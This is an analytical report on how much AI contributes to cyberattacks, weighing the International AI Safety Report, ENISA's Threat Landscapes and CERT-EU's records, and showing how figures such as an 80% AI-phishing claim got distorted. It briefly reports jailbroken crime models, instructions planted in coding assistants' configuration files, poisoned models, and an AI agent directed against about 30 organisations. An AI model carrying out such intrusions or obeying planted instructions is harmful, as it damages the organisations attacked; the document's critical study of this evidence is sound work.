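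The steepest increases are in the theft of data and passwords. Zscaler, a security company, found that ten major ransomware families had stolen 92.7% more data. Microsoft reported 87% more ransomware and other destructive attacks and 23% more attempts to steal credentials. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, also reported an 87% increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. Specific cases of AI use include an attacker who relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to write malware. Bengio and colleagues still judge AI's contribution to be limited, but add that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. This is the only statement in the table about what attackers would have done without AI, and so the only one about uplift in the strict sense.

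The evidence of a trend in attack development is Microsoft's observation that criminals turn flaws into exploits faster, which leaves less time to install fixes. The table gives no figure for this. Check Point, another security company, says criminals increasingly use AI to create and improve the steps of a malware attack, and Palo Alto Networks found AI-generated content in a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether AI enabled substantial attacks that were beyond the attackers' own skills.

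The four judgements use two different scales. For phishing and influence operations, Bengio and colleagues estimate how likely it is that AI contributed at all, and for the other two threats, they estimate how important its contribution was. AI could be "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and still account for only 2% of that rise. The table therefore can't show that AI matters more in phishing than in data theft.

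Neither the table nor the description of the report's method gives a numerical range for "likely" or "very likely". The British yardstick doesn't include "very likely", so readers have to guess the percentage.

According to a note under the table, phishing is outside the scope of the cyber section and appears only for comparison. Influence operations have their own section. In the two remaining rows, which are about breaking into computers, AI is "likely secondary". This finding is much more modest than the statement, just after the table, that AI is contributing to observed increases in the speed and scale of attacks.

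### How much of the evidence comes from companies

An asterisk in the reference list marks a source as industry-affiliated, meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. In practice, Bengio and colleagues also put asterisks on reports from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Dragos.

The cyber section, including its table, box and captions, cites 92 numbered references, counting each once. (Two of them are versions of the same paper under different titles.) Of the 92, 32 (35%) have an asterisk, which is one measure of the section's dependence on industry. Anthropic issued seven of the 32, Google and OpenAI four each, and Microsoft three. Another seven come from security companies.

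The share of sources with an asterisk varies widely between passages. Every source for the statement that state-linked groups use AI has one, as does every source for the trade in AI hacking tools, the malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, and the intrusion in which a model did most of the work. In the table of threats, 11 of the 14 sources have one, including all eight in the two rows about breaking into computers. No source has one in the passages on what will decide the offence–defence balance or on why defenders struggle to adopt AI.

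Companies therefore provide nearly all the evidence of what attackers do with AI, while academics, think tanks and public bodies provide most of the argument about where it may lead. The finding that there is "now strong evidence" that attackers use AI relies almost entirely on publications from a handful of firms. One Anthropic report from August 2025 supports six passages, so a mistake in it could affect all six.

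Independent sources can sometimes confirm a company's claim. Bengio and colleagues cite both Google's announcement and the US government's vulnerability database for the flaw that Google's agent Big Sleep found in database software. There is no comparable public record of conversations between hackers and chatbots.

Three of the sources without an asterisk come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps to run the report's secretariat, so the lack of an asterisk doesn't mean that a source is independent of the report.

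### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem governments face because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work or that do harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report doesn't say which mistake is worse. It sets out what researchers know and don't know, and each section on a risk has a passage on gaps in the evidence.

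Both sides of the dilemma appear in cybersecurity. If a government made AI companies block all questions about hacking, it would also take a useful tool away from people who repair software. But a government that saw no urgency in February 2026 because AI could not yet manage long attacks was relying on a finding that new models made obsolete about two months later.

The argument depends on conclusive evidence arriving if a government waits long enough. But according to the cyber section, incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Ten more years of the same kinds of records could therefore leave the question as open as it is now.

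Governments also have options besides acting early or waiting. Some measures produce evidence and do little harm if the threat turns out to be small. Bengio and colleagues list incident reporting as a way to gather evidence. Requiring investigators to record any signs of AI use in a standard way would cost little, and would be useful whether AI proved to be a major or minor cause of attacks.

The report's introduction names cybersecurity as an area that now has robust empirical evidence. The evidence is robust on what AI can do and whether attackers use it, but not on the harm AI has added, which matters most to a government deciding whether to act.

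### Criticisms of the method

The UK's published principles for the series, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for a shared, up-to-date understanding of AI safety. These aims conflict because each round of review that brings in more people also takes time, so the evidence is older when the report comes out.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the report, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving far too fast for a single annual report to keep up. Their solution was the Key Updates, which were meant to be timely without lowering the report's standards. This works only if the updates keep coming, and in June 2026 the Australian government's list showed none since the February edition.

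A text with so many reviewers may also be too cautious. Bolder wording would not have helped readers of the cyber section much, however, because its flat statement that AI "cannot yet execute" attacks autonomously has held up less well than the hedged ones. Giving a date and a model name for each finding about what AI could or could not do would have helped more.

Another criticism is that the report concentrates too much on the most advanced AI. When the series was new, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that it had achieved a great deal in a short time, but had a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. The second edition narrowed the scope further, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio defends this choice in the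 foreword, arguing that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone else covers the rest. In cybersecurity, the awkward result is that the cyber section leaves out phishing, even though the report's firmest judgement about AI's contribution concerns it. Phishing doesn't require a frontier model. Scams have their own section elsewhere in the report, but a hospital manager who turned to the pages on cyberattacks would read a good deal about autonomous agents and very little about fake emails.

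### How a hedge got lost

Many people know the 220-page report only from summaries, which can leave out its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. But ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for people who manage corporate data and legal evidence, wrote in *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats for Cyber, IG, and eDiscovery* that the report reveals "an offense-defense imbalance that keeps tilting toward attackers".

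The article correctly reports that the lack of standards for AI security tools holds back defenders but not attackers. It then tells readers to treat "this asymmetry" as a planning assumption. The error probably arose from generalizing this one obstacle to the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The phrase "keeps tilting" also adds a trend that Bengio and colleagues never described.

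ComplexDiscovery also lists the increases of 32%, 92.7% and 87% without the judgements that accompany them in the table, so its readers don't learn that Bengio and colleagues considered AI secondary to other factors in the growth of ransomware. The article takes the mix-up over the 77% figure further by saying that DARPA's contest had more than 400 mostly human teams.

Bengio's comments at the launch were less cautious than the report's wording. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the chair said that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. His claim was about policing the models. Defenders could still gain the advantage by repairing their software faster, but a hasty reader could easily take the remark to mean that attackers are winning.

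Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, written for security professionals, repeats the 32% increase but notes that the report doesn't say AI caused it.

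## The ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 and its sourcing errors

ENISA released its Threat Landscape 2025 on 1 October 2025 (Reed, *EU says threats of cyberattacks are on the rise*, 2025). It covers 4,875 incidents between 1 July 2024 and 30 June 2025. Its best-known statement about AI is that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering (attacks that trick people rather than break software) worldwide. That number came from a measurement by a company that sells email security, not from the 4,875 incidents, and its meaning had changed by the time it appeared in ENISA's summary. The report later became known for a second problem, when researchers found that some of its footnotes were wrong and that ENISA had used AI on the text without saying so.

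### What the incident data cover

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its incidents from open sources and adds anonymised information from EU member states and ENISA's partners. About 77% of the incidents were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it slows down or fails. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, carried out most of these attacks and did little damage. Only 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service, according to ENISA's press text for the report, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. Intrusions made up 17.8% of the total, or roughly 870 cases.

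The collection favours attacks that are easy to see. Hacktivists and ransomware gangs often announce their own attacks, while researchers typically document a spying campaign six months to more than four years late. Boutemeur and colleagues also warn that more reports of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than a faster pace of attacks, a warning that applies to AI more than to most subjects.

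The report's overview of the data sorts incidents by type, method of entry, malicious code, outcome and objective, but not by whether the attacker used AI. The data therefore cannot show what share of attacks on the EU involved AI or whether that share grew.

The figures on phishing don't fill the gap. Phishing was the way in for about 60% of "observed cases", but these cases can't be all 4,875 incidents, because more than three-quarters of those were DDoS attacks. The overview doesn't give the number of phishing cases. In 73% of phishing cases, ENISA's analysts could not classify what happened after the message. Since they often don't know whether an email led to a break-in, they are unlikely to know whether a model wrote it.

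### What ENISA reports about AI

The report's section on AI is about a page and a half long and has the title "Predictable use of AI". Its findings differ in how firmly Boutemeur and colleagues state them:

| Subject | Finding | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Over 80% of phishing emails used AI to some extent | "reportedly" |
| Fraud and malware | Criminals use deepfakes to impersonate people, and AI to develop malware | Stated as fact |
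| Altered models | Groups use jailbroken or retrained models to automate deception and write tools faster | "observed" |
| AI built for crime | Groups are moving to customised tools on their own servers | "likely" |
| State-linked groups | Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea use commercial models, mainly as research assistants | "reported" |
| AI as bait | Fake websites for popular AI tools deliver malware | Attributed to "multiple sources" |
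| AI supply chain | Attackers use poisoned models and code packages to spread malicious software | "reportedly" |

Boutemeur and colleagues use terms of probability, such as "likely", to separate their own assessments from what other sources reported, so "reportedly" marks a claim that ENISA is passing on.

A jailbroken model is one whose built-in refusals a user has bypassed. The report names WormGPT, EscapeGPT and FraudGPT as examples of jailbroken or retrained models. ENISA says that until early 2025, attackers mostly tried to improve existing operations with consumer tools and did not achieve breakthrough capabilities. Boutemeur and colleagues were more concerned about AI systems built for crime from the start, such as Xanthorox AI, which allegedly runs on local servers, out of any AI company's reach. This is the only AI finding in the table that they present as their own probability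 judgement, and it rests on one named product and one footnote.

The ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 reports that state-linked groups used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly to work faster, and also for reconnaissance and avoiding detection. The North Korean group Famous Chollima used AI to create convincing LinkedIn profiles and to communicate with the organisations it targeted.

The AI supply chain consists of the models, code packages and assistants that programmers get from others. Attackers hid malicious code in machine-learning models hosted online, and researchers showed how someone could plant instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read. Another risk is "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a package name that AI assistants tend to invent and waits for a programmer to install it. Boutemeur and colleagues note that people misuse AI tools more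 often than they try to compromise AI systems. Their section mixes attacks with demonstrations and has no year-by-year count of supply-chain attacks. In its press text, ENISA nevertheless says that such attacks "are on the rise".

Criminals can build the fake websites without AI. Someone who puts malware on a copy of a video generator's home page is exploiting the product's popularity, so a count of "AI-related" incidents that included these sites would be a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers.

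Of the 34 footnotes in the AI section of the current version, 30 lead to companies, mostly ones that sell security products. The other four lead to CNN, the EU police agency Europol, a trade news site and a research paper. None leads to ENISA's incident data. The section is in effect a short review of company publications, and it relies on them much more heavily than the cyber section of the *International AI Safety Report* does. Some of the material is older than the period under review, such as the CNN story about a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong, which dates from February 2024.

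The executive summary calls AI "a defining element of the threat landscape". Neither the incident data nor this section supports a claim that strong.

### Where the 80% came from

The executive summary gives no footnote for the 80%, but the AI section has one citing KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025). KnowBe4 sells security training and an email filter called Defend. Using data from Defend, it found that 82.6% of phishing emails between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025 "utilized AI". In a press release, KnowBe4 (2025) described the same result as the share of the emails it had analysed that showed "some use of AI".

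KnowBe4 doesn't give the number of emails or the countries they came from. Customers add Defend to the filters they already have, so the sample may contain unusually many emails that can get past filters. KnowBe4 also doesn't define "some use of AI", which could mean that a chatbot wrote the whole message or that a criminal used one to translate a sentence.

It also does not explain how it recognised AI. This is the most serious gap because, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs lower the barrier for entry into cybercrime*, an earlier edition of the same series found that no person or tool could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack. Egress, an email security company that KnowBe4 later bought, published that edition in October 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds* explains that detection is difficult because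 most detectors need at least 250 characters of text and become more accurate with longer samples. Of the phishing emails that Egress studied, 44.9% had fewer than 250 characters and another 26.5% had fewer than 500, so detectors were unreliable or useless on 71.4% of them.

By the 2025 edition, the average phishing email was 1,058 characters long, which should make AI-generated text easier to detect. But a few very long emails can raise an average, and KnowBe4 doesn't say which detector it used or how often that detector misclassified human writing as AI-generated.

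KnowBe4 also says in the same report that 76.4% of all phishing attacks in 2024 had at least one "polymorphic" feature, meaning that the attacker sent many emails that differed only slightly. But its chart of such emails never goes above 74.3% in any month. The monthly values average 57%, close to the share that KnowBe4 gives for mass-mailed phishing alone, so the chart may leave out other kinds, though it isn't labelled that way. KnowBe4 found signs of AI in 90.9% of the polymorphic emails it inspected. Its examples of polymorphism include subject lines ending in random characters, which a simple script can produce, and it doesn't say whether it counted features like these as signs of AI.

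The 82.6% figure may still be roughly right for KnowBe4's customers, since a criminal can polish an email with a chatbot in seconds. If so, it would be evidence that criminals use AI, but not that AI makes them more capable.

ENISA's AI section keeps fairly close to the source. It gives the months and refers to phishing emails that used AI "to some extent", though it extends the result from the emails that one product analysed to "all phishing emails identified". The executive summary goes much further and has AI-supported campaigns making up "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". That sentence differs from KnowBe4's finding in three ways:

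- It counts campaigns where KnowBe4 counted emails. Suppose ten campaigns send 1,000 emails between them, and the largest, which sends 826, is the only one that uses AI. AI is then behind 82.6% of the emails but only 10% of the campaigns.
- It replaces phishing emails with all social engineering, which also includes scam phone calls, text messages and fake job interviews. If 826 of 1,000 phishing emails used AI, and so did 100 of 1,000 scam calls and texts, the combined share would be 46%.
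- It applies to the whole world a result from the customers of one company.

ENISA could not have calculated a worldwide number from its own incidents either, because they concern the EU and most involve no message to analyse. Readers could tell from "reportedly" that the number came from another source, but not that the summary had changed what the number measured.

### Repetition, with and without "reportedly"

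ENISA's press text repeated the sentence from the summary and kept "reportedly", as did Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns*. Other articles dropped the word within days. Paganini's *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (2025), published on 6 October, left it out of a summary of the findings but also quoted ENISA's original wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* presented the number as ENISA's own claim. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* stated the number as fact and referred to "social engineering incidents", which suggests a worldwide count of incidents.

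KnowBe4's blog post *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* then reproduced ENISA's sentence about 80% of social engineering worldwide as the agency's finding. Readers of both the company's report and the agency's could easily mistake them for two independent sources that agree, when ENISA had taken its number from KnowBe4.

### The wrong footnotes

In January 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that two ENISA reports cited sources that didn't exist. Ground News' *Cyberagentur Enisa* (2026) dates the first coverage to 8 January. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a university of applied sciences in Gelsenkirchen, discovered the errors. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, they became suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive, and the source links failed when they clicked on them. In one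 of the two reports, 26 of 492 footnotes, or about 5%, were wrong.

ENISA published the two reports in October and November 2025. The journalist hatr, who spoke to one of the researchers, says the 5% figure for dead links refers to the Threat Landscape 2025.

Links often die for innocent reasons, such as a company reorganising its website, but the kind of error here pointed to AI. One footnote gave a Microsoft web address containing "APT29", many companies' name for a group of Russian hackers. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and is strict about its own names, so it would be unlikely to use "APT29" in a web address. A language model could easily produce such an address, because it generates text that looks probable, and "Microsoft" and "APT29" often appear together in writing about Russian hackers.

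ENISA accepted responsibility for what it called "deficiencies". It attributed them to "human errors" and said that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that, in ENISA's account, the AI had accidentally altered links during editing and the content of the reports remained valid. (osna.fm also mentions an "internal investigation", but both it and heise credit the discovery to the outside researchers.)

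That explanation is plausible. A language model asked to improve a paragraph usually rewrites all of it, including any web addresses, and can change part of an address to something that looks more natural. The claim would then still have a real source, even though the link is broken. Heise describes the sources as fabricated, which would be worse, because the claims might then have no support. To find out which happened, someone would have to check each of the 26 footnotes by looking for a real page that supports the sentence. Neither heise nor osna.fm lists the footnotes.

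Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, was most troubled that a public authority responsible for reliable and traceable reports had not produced one, when a single click would have exposed the problem. The criticism is fair by ENISA's own standards. On its *Cyber Threats* page, which describes the series, ENISA gives the purpose of the footnotes as "to validate findings and statements", and the methodology it issued two months before the report (ENISA, 2025) includes a step called "Validate Sources".

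The current text is version 1.2, from January 2026. Its change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". The log doesn't identify which footnotes ENISA changed or how many. Neither the log nor the opening pages, which credit authors, contributors and reviewers, mention AI. The December entry shows that ENISA had begun to correct references before the story broke. A 2026 policy text in the files of the Council of the EU cites the report by its October 2025 date, so readers can't tell which version to consult.

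### Which AI claims were affected

None of the published examples of wrong footnotes concerns a claim about AI. The Microsoft link was about Russian hackers, while the AI section's passage on state-linked use covers Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups.

Some of the 26 errors may still have been in that section. If they were scattered at random over the 492 footnotes, a section with 34 footnotes would contain about two, and the chance that it contained none would be about 15%. The errors were probably clustered, though, because an editor who ran only some passages through an AI tool would have produced clusters. Comparing the footnotes in the October version with those in version 1.2 would settle the question.

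The 80% figure appears in a KnowBe4 report published in March 2025, so the claim was not invented, even if the link was broken in October. The passage on AI that Paganini quoted five days after publication appears word for word in version 1.2, so the corrections did not change it.

The sourcing errors are weak evidence against the incident data. Footnotes mainly support the examples in the text, while the percentages come from ENISA's collection of incidents. If AI only made small edits to finished text, it had no part in classifying an incident as a DDoS attack or identifying the victim as a ministry. However, outsiders have only ENISA's statement that AI's role was this limited. They also can't recount the 4,875 incidents, because the appendices list attack techniques and vulnerabilities but not the incidents themselves. The footnotes are the easiest part of the report for outsiders to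 check, and a 5% error rate there is a reason to want an independent check of the rest, though it doesn't show that 5% of the incidents are wrong.

In April 2026 ENISA (2026) adopted a policy on its own use of AI, which doesn't mention the affair. Staff and contractors may use AI to edit and proofread a public document, but not to draft significant portions of it. They must acknowledge any use of AI, and people must verify every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes. Anyone following these rules would have found the dead links. The sentence about 80% of social engineering could still have got through, because the footnote in the AI section works and the mistake is only visible when someone compares the sentence with the KnowBe4 report.

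## What European incident records show: the ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 and CERT-EU

The next edition, the *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), was published on 22 September 2026 and covers incidents from January to December 2025. CERT-EU had reported on the same year in April, describing how attackers got into EU institutions in the nine most serious cases. Both agencies conclude that attackers kept adopting AI. But victims are least likely to notice the use of AI in the break-ins that did the most harm, and both sets of records end before the 2026 models came out.

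### A larger count that is hard to compare

ENISA recorded 8,257 incidents, 69% more than in the 2025 edition. They came from the same kinds of source as before: mainly open sources, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, explains, plus anonymised information from member states and partners. The mix of incidents also changed. In the executive summary, ENISA (2026) gives a much larger share to break-ins than the previous edition did:

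| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS attacks | About 77% | 51.3% |
| Break-ins | 17.8% ("intrusions"), about 870 | 39.5% ("unauthorised access"), about 3,260 |

Break-ins seem to have nearly quadrupled between the two editions, but a change in how ENISA counted is a much more likely explanation than a real increase of that size, whether from AI or another cause. The editions overlap from January to June 2025. Even if all 870 intrusions in the 2025 edition had happened in those six months, the second half of the year would need about 2,390 more to reach the new total, a monthly rate over five times the earlier average. "Unauthorised access" may include cases that "intrusions" did not, or new sources may have added break-ins that ENISA would previously have missed. ENISA could settle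 the question by publishing both counts for the six months that the editions share.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the damage. Pogorelec describes a ransomware attack on one Swedish IT supplier that affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

ENISA gives figures of 77.8% for phishing and 60.4% for exploited vulnerabilities. These add up to more than 100%, so the first is probably a share of social engineering incidents and the second a share of unauthorised access incidents. If so, attackers exploited a software flaw in roughly 1,970 break-ins. An AI model that writes better emails would therefore affect a different part of the record from one that finds flaws faster.

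### What ENISA concludes about AI

The executive summary has one sentence about attackers' use of AI in 2025, which describes the "continued integration of artificial intelligence into malicious cyber activities" by criminals, state-linked groups and groups that run covert influence campaigns. The sentences around it report that 57.3% of incidents had an ideological motive, 29.3% had a financial one, and 5.9% were cyberespionage. The sentence on AI has no number and cites no source, so readers of the summary can't tell whether it is based on ENISA's own incident data, a partner's information or a security company's report.

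The acknowledgements list the EU diplomatic service's communications division, Europol, and three bodies through which the car industry, airlines and internet domain registries share information about attacks. They don't list any security company or AI developer. Companies may still be the source of the claim, because the AI section of the 2025 edition mostly cited company publications. The 2026 table of contents doesn't list a section on AI.

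The other conclusion is a forecast. ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the press release for the report, states that "emerging AI models are expected to be increasingly used" in malicious operations. This is reasonable, but incidents from 2025 can't confirm it. "Expected" is also less precise than a term from a probability scale.

The summary is less specific about attacks on AI systems than the 2025 edition, which described poisoned models and attacks on coding assistants. The summary lists supply chains, outside providers and cloud environments as targets in 2025, and an attack on an AI system could fall under any of these. The opening disclaimer describes one defensive use of AI, by ENISA itself.

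### The new disclaimer

After the controversy over incorrect footnotes, ENISA added a statement about its methods. ENISA says it used AI "in a limited capacity to support collection and processing of data" and that experts reviewed all the results. It also says that "no AI-generated content was used in this report" and that all references were "accessible at the time of publishing".

The promise about references covers dead links, which any reader could have found, but not working links to sources that don't match the claim, as happened with the 80% figure for phishing.

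The statement about data is more important. ENISA had previously said that it used AI for minor editing, where a mistake spoils a sentence or a web address. A mistake in collecting or processing data could put an incident in the wrong category or count it twice, and outsiders couldn't tell. Expert review reduces this risk, but in the disclaimer ENISA doesn't give an error rate or say whether using AI increased the number of incidents it found.

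### CERT-EU and the nine significant incidents

CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) attributes part of the increases it recorded since 2024 to wider monitoring, because the team greatly expanded its use of automation and AI to monitor attacks in 2025. The number of attackers it identified rose from 110 to 174, for instance, and the number of targeted software products that EU institutions use rose from 110 to 198. A defender's use of AI can therefore make attacks appear to increase even if attackers' behaviour has not changed.

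CERT-EU collects what it calls malicious activity of interest. Only 25% of this activity concerned the EU institutions themselves. The rest affected what CERT-EU calls their ecosystem, which includes their suppliers, partners, software and the countries where they work. The 174 attackers therefore did not all attack the institutions. CERT-EU ranked them by how exposed the institutions were:

| Exposure | Attackers | Typical reason |
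|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | Caused a significant incident at an EU institution |
| High | 34 | Targeted an institution without causing a significant incident |
| Medium | 83 | For example, targeted at least two parts of the ecosystem |
| Low | 52 | Affected one part of the ecosystem |

Significant incidents fell from 15 in 2024 to nine in 2025. CERT-EU says the cause is unclear and doesn't interpret the fall as a sign of fewer threats or better defences. This caution is right, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten if the underlying rate had stayed the same and the incidents were independent. Several of the nine incidents involved the same attacker, so they were less independent than this calculation assumes, which makes chance an even better explanation.

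In seven of the nine incidents, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. Two involved zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Two involved industrial control systems, two involved a type of memory error called a stack-based buffer overflow, and one involved a firewall. In the eighth incident, the attackers got in through a service provider with access to an institution's internal systems. CERT-EU could not determine how the ninth began. CERT-EU doesn't mention AI in its account of how attackers got in for any of the nine incidents.

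CERT-EU infers motives from an attack's apparent aim, the victim and the attacker's behaviour, and says this is "not an exact science". To identify the country of origin, it relies on technical evidence from trusted partners and reputable sources, and warns that attackers may plant false clues. It also doesn't automatically accept a well-known company's conclusion about who was responsible. Microsoft linked a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software to three Chinese groups, but CERT-EU withheld judgement and tracked the activity under its own label.

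### Three claims about AI, and where they come from

CERT-EU concludes that attackers "sharpened their use of AI" in 2025 to write phishing emails and malicious scripts and to automate their operations. It supports this with one general observation and two cases:

| Claim | CERT-EU's wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used cloned voices, personalised emails and deepfakes of officials | "observed" | No count or named case |
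| A China-linked group used language models for phishing in October 2025 | "likely" | A report by the security company Volexity |
| A China-linked group directed an AI agent at 30 organisations in September 2025 | "likely" in the text, but not in the key findings | A footnote to a Google post about phone scams |

Targeted phishing emails fell from 41% to 31% of the methods attackers used to get in, while phone-based phishing increased. This increase is not good evidence that attackers are using AI to clone voices. In CERT-EU's main example, which affected more than 90 organisations worldwide, criminals phoned employees, pretended to be carrying out urgent IT checks and persuaded them to approve a malicious app. CERT-EU doesn't mention cloned voices in this case, and a confident caller wouldn't need one.

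In the October case, CERT-EU judged AI use "likely" because of the campaign's pace, its variety and what it calls "incoherent decision-making". The emails used many invented identities and were in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. This is good circumstantial evidence, because a human team that could write in five languages would probably not make such strange decisions. However, investigators are more likely to notice AI when attackers use it badly, since a group that checked its model's emails before sending them would leave fewer signs.

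CERT-EU's footnote for the September case mistakenly leads to a Google post about the phone scams, which CERT-EU also cites elsewhere for those scams. The date, the Chinese link and the 30 targets match an intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and that also appears in the *International AI Safety Report*. Both assessments therefore rely on Anthropic's account of its own model, so neither confirms the other.

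CERT-EU also words this case more strongly in its key findings than in its main text. The main text says the campaign "likely" used an AI agent, but the key findings drop "likely" and say the attacker directed one, "achieving autonomous intrusion in a small number of cases". The *International AI Safety Report* describes people intervening at a few decisions, so "autonomous" is too strong unless it refers only to the steps between those decisions.

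### How investigators would recognise AI

CERT-EU names two cases of AI use in 2025, and its account of the nine significant incidents contains none. This doesn't mean that AI played no part in the nine. Investigators would have needed evidence, and the possible kinds differ greatly in strength:

- An AI developer's logs are the strongest evidence, but the victim doesn't have them.
- Malware that contacts an AI service while running may contain the service's address or the instructions for the model. Investigators can find these in the file, but most malware doesn't need a model once somebody has written it.
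- Code may contain unusually tidy explanatory comments or other habits typical of AI. This is weak evidence, because a programmer may write that way or copy code from someone who used AI.
- An attack may be very fast or run against many targets at once. An ordinary script or a large team can have the same effect.

The worm Shai-Hulud may count as an AI incident in one record and not in another. In September 2025 it compromised more than 500 packages in a public collection of code that programmers build into their own software. A second wave in November stole passwords and republished infected packages even faster. CERT-EU describes both waves as supply-chain attacks and doesn't mention AI. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a finding by Palo Alto Networks of AI-generated content in a worm, probably Shai-Hulud. The worm's speed doesn't show whether AI was used, because worms were spreading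 quickly long before language models existed.

Exploited vulnerabilities leave even fewer signs of AI use. In one of the nine incidents, an unknown attacker broke into two firewalls at an EU institution. CERT-EU considers it "highly likely" that the attacker exploited a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. If investigators can't be certain which method the attacker used, they are unlikely to find out whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, since the firewall receives the same data either way.

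AI use is easiest to recognise in phishing emails, where investigators have a text to study, and hardest to recognise in exploited vulnerabilities, which caused most of the significant incidents. CERT-EU found that phishing, especially by email, had little success for the number of attempts. An agency that counted visible signs of AI would therefore find them mostly in failed attacks, and might wrongly conclude that AI makes little difference to serious break-ins.

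### "Substantial" threats and "industrialised" attacks

On 10 November 2026, ENISA published its two-yearly report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union. According to *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026), it covers 2025 and 2026, so it includes part of the year that the Threat Landscape leaves out.

ENISA rates the threat level as "substantial". EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that this means attackers may target organisations directly or break into them through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and that serious disruption is a realistic possibility for essential services and EU institutions. On the British yardstick, "realistic possibility" would mean about 40% to just under 50%, but EconoTimes gives no numerical range or time period. The rating covers threats from every cause, including hacktivists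 and ordinary ransomware, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI.

The rating is also too coarse to show gradual change, so AI-driven attacks could increase a lot without changing it. *ENISA* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the level "remains" substantial, even though AI models improved a great deal over the period.

The most quoted phrase about AI, that it is "industrialising" cyberattacks, comes from the headline of Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). The headline credits ENISA with the idea but doesn't put the word in quotation marks, and the line below it mentions opportunities for both attack and defence. Neither Kitson nor EconoTimes uses the word. The fullest account, Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, quotes a milder passage in which ENISA describes AI as a multiplier that increases the capacity of attackers and defenders alike.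 ENISA adds that better models are speeding up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

"Industrialising" also implies much higher output per worker at a lower unit cost. In cybercrime, evidence of this would be more victims per group, lower costs per attack, or a shorter time to exploit. The press accounts of the report contain no such figures. Kitson lists convincing phishing messages, deepfakes, faster discovery of vulnerabilities, malware development and fake websites. Apart from the faster discovery of vulnerabilities, these uses already appeared in the 2025 Threat Landscape. The list shows that criminals use AI for many things, but not that AI has made them more productive.

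ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, cited frontier AI and cyber incidents in cooling systems as reasons to share information faster. Anadolu Ajansı doesn't report any claim that AI caused those incidents.

### Why the records lag behind the models

When the Threat Landscape 2026 was published, its newest incident was almost nine months old and its oldest almost 21. CERT-EU published sooner, just over three months after the end of 2025, but attackers in both datasets could only have used models that existed that year.

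The important changes in capability came after 2025. The agent that completed RAND's simulated attacks ran on models from April 2026, and the OpenAI models that broke into AISI's test network are newer. ENISA (2026) addressed the newer models in a separate advisory paper in July, two months before it published its incident data for 2025. If ENISA keeps to its present timetable, it will cover attacks from autumn 2026 in a Threat Landscape published in autumn 2027.

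Some of the delay is unavoidable, because spying campaigns come to light late and attackers need time to adopt a new model. Late discovery leaves even the record of 2025 incomplete, especially for the state-linked groups most able to use AI well. A record with no sign of AI-driven break-ins in 2025 therefore provides almost no evidence about late 2026, and the modest evidence from 2025 cannot refute a warning based on tests of newer models.

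### What better records could show

Incident records can establish a minimum for how much attackers use AI, because each well-documented case of AI use involves at least one attacker. They can also show which routes into a network lead to the most damage. They rarely show how much AI helped an attacker (uplift), because that requires a comparison with what the same attacker would have done without it.

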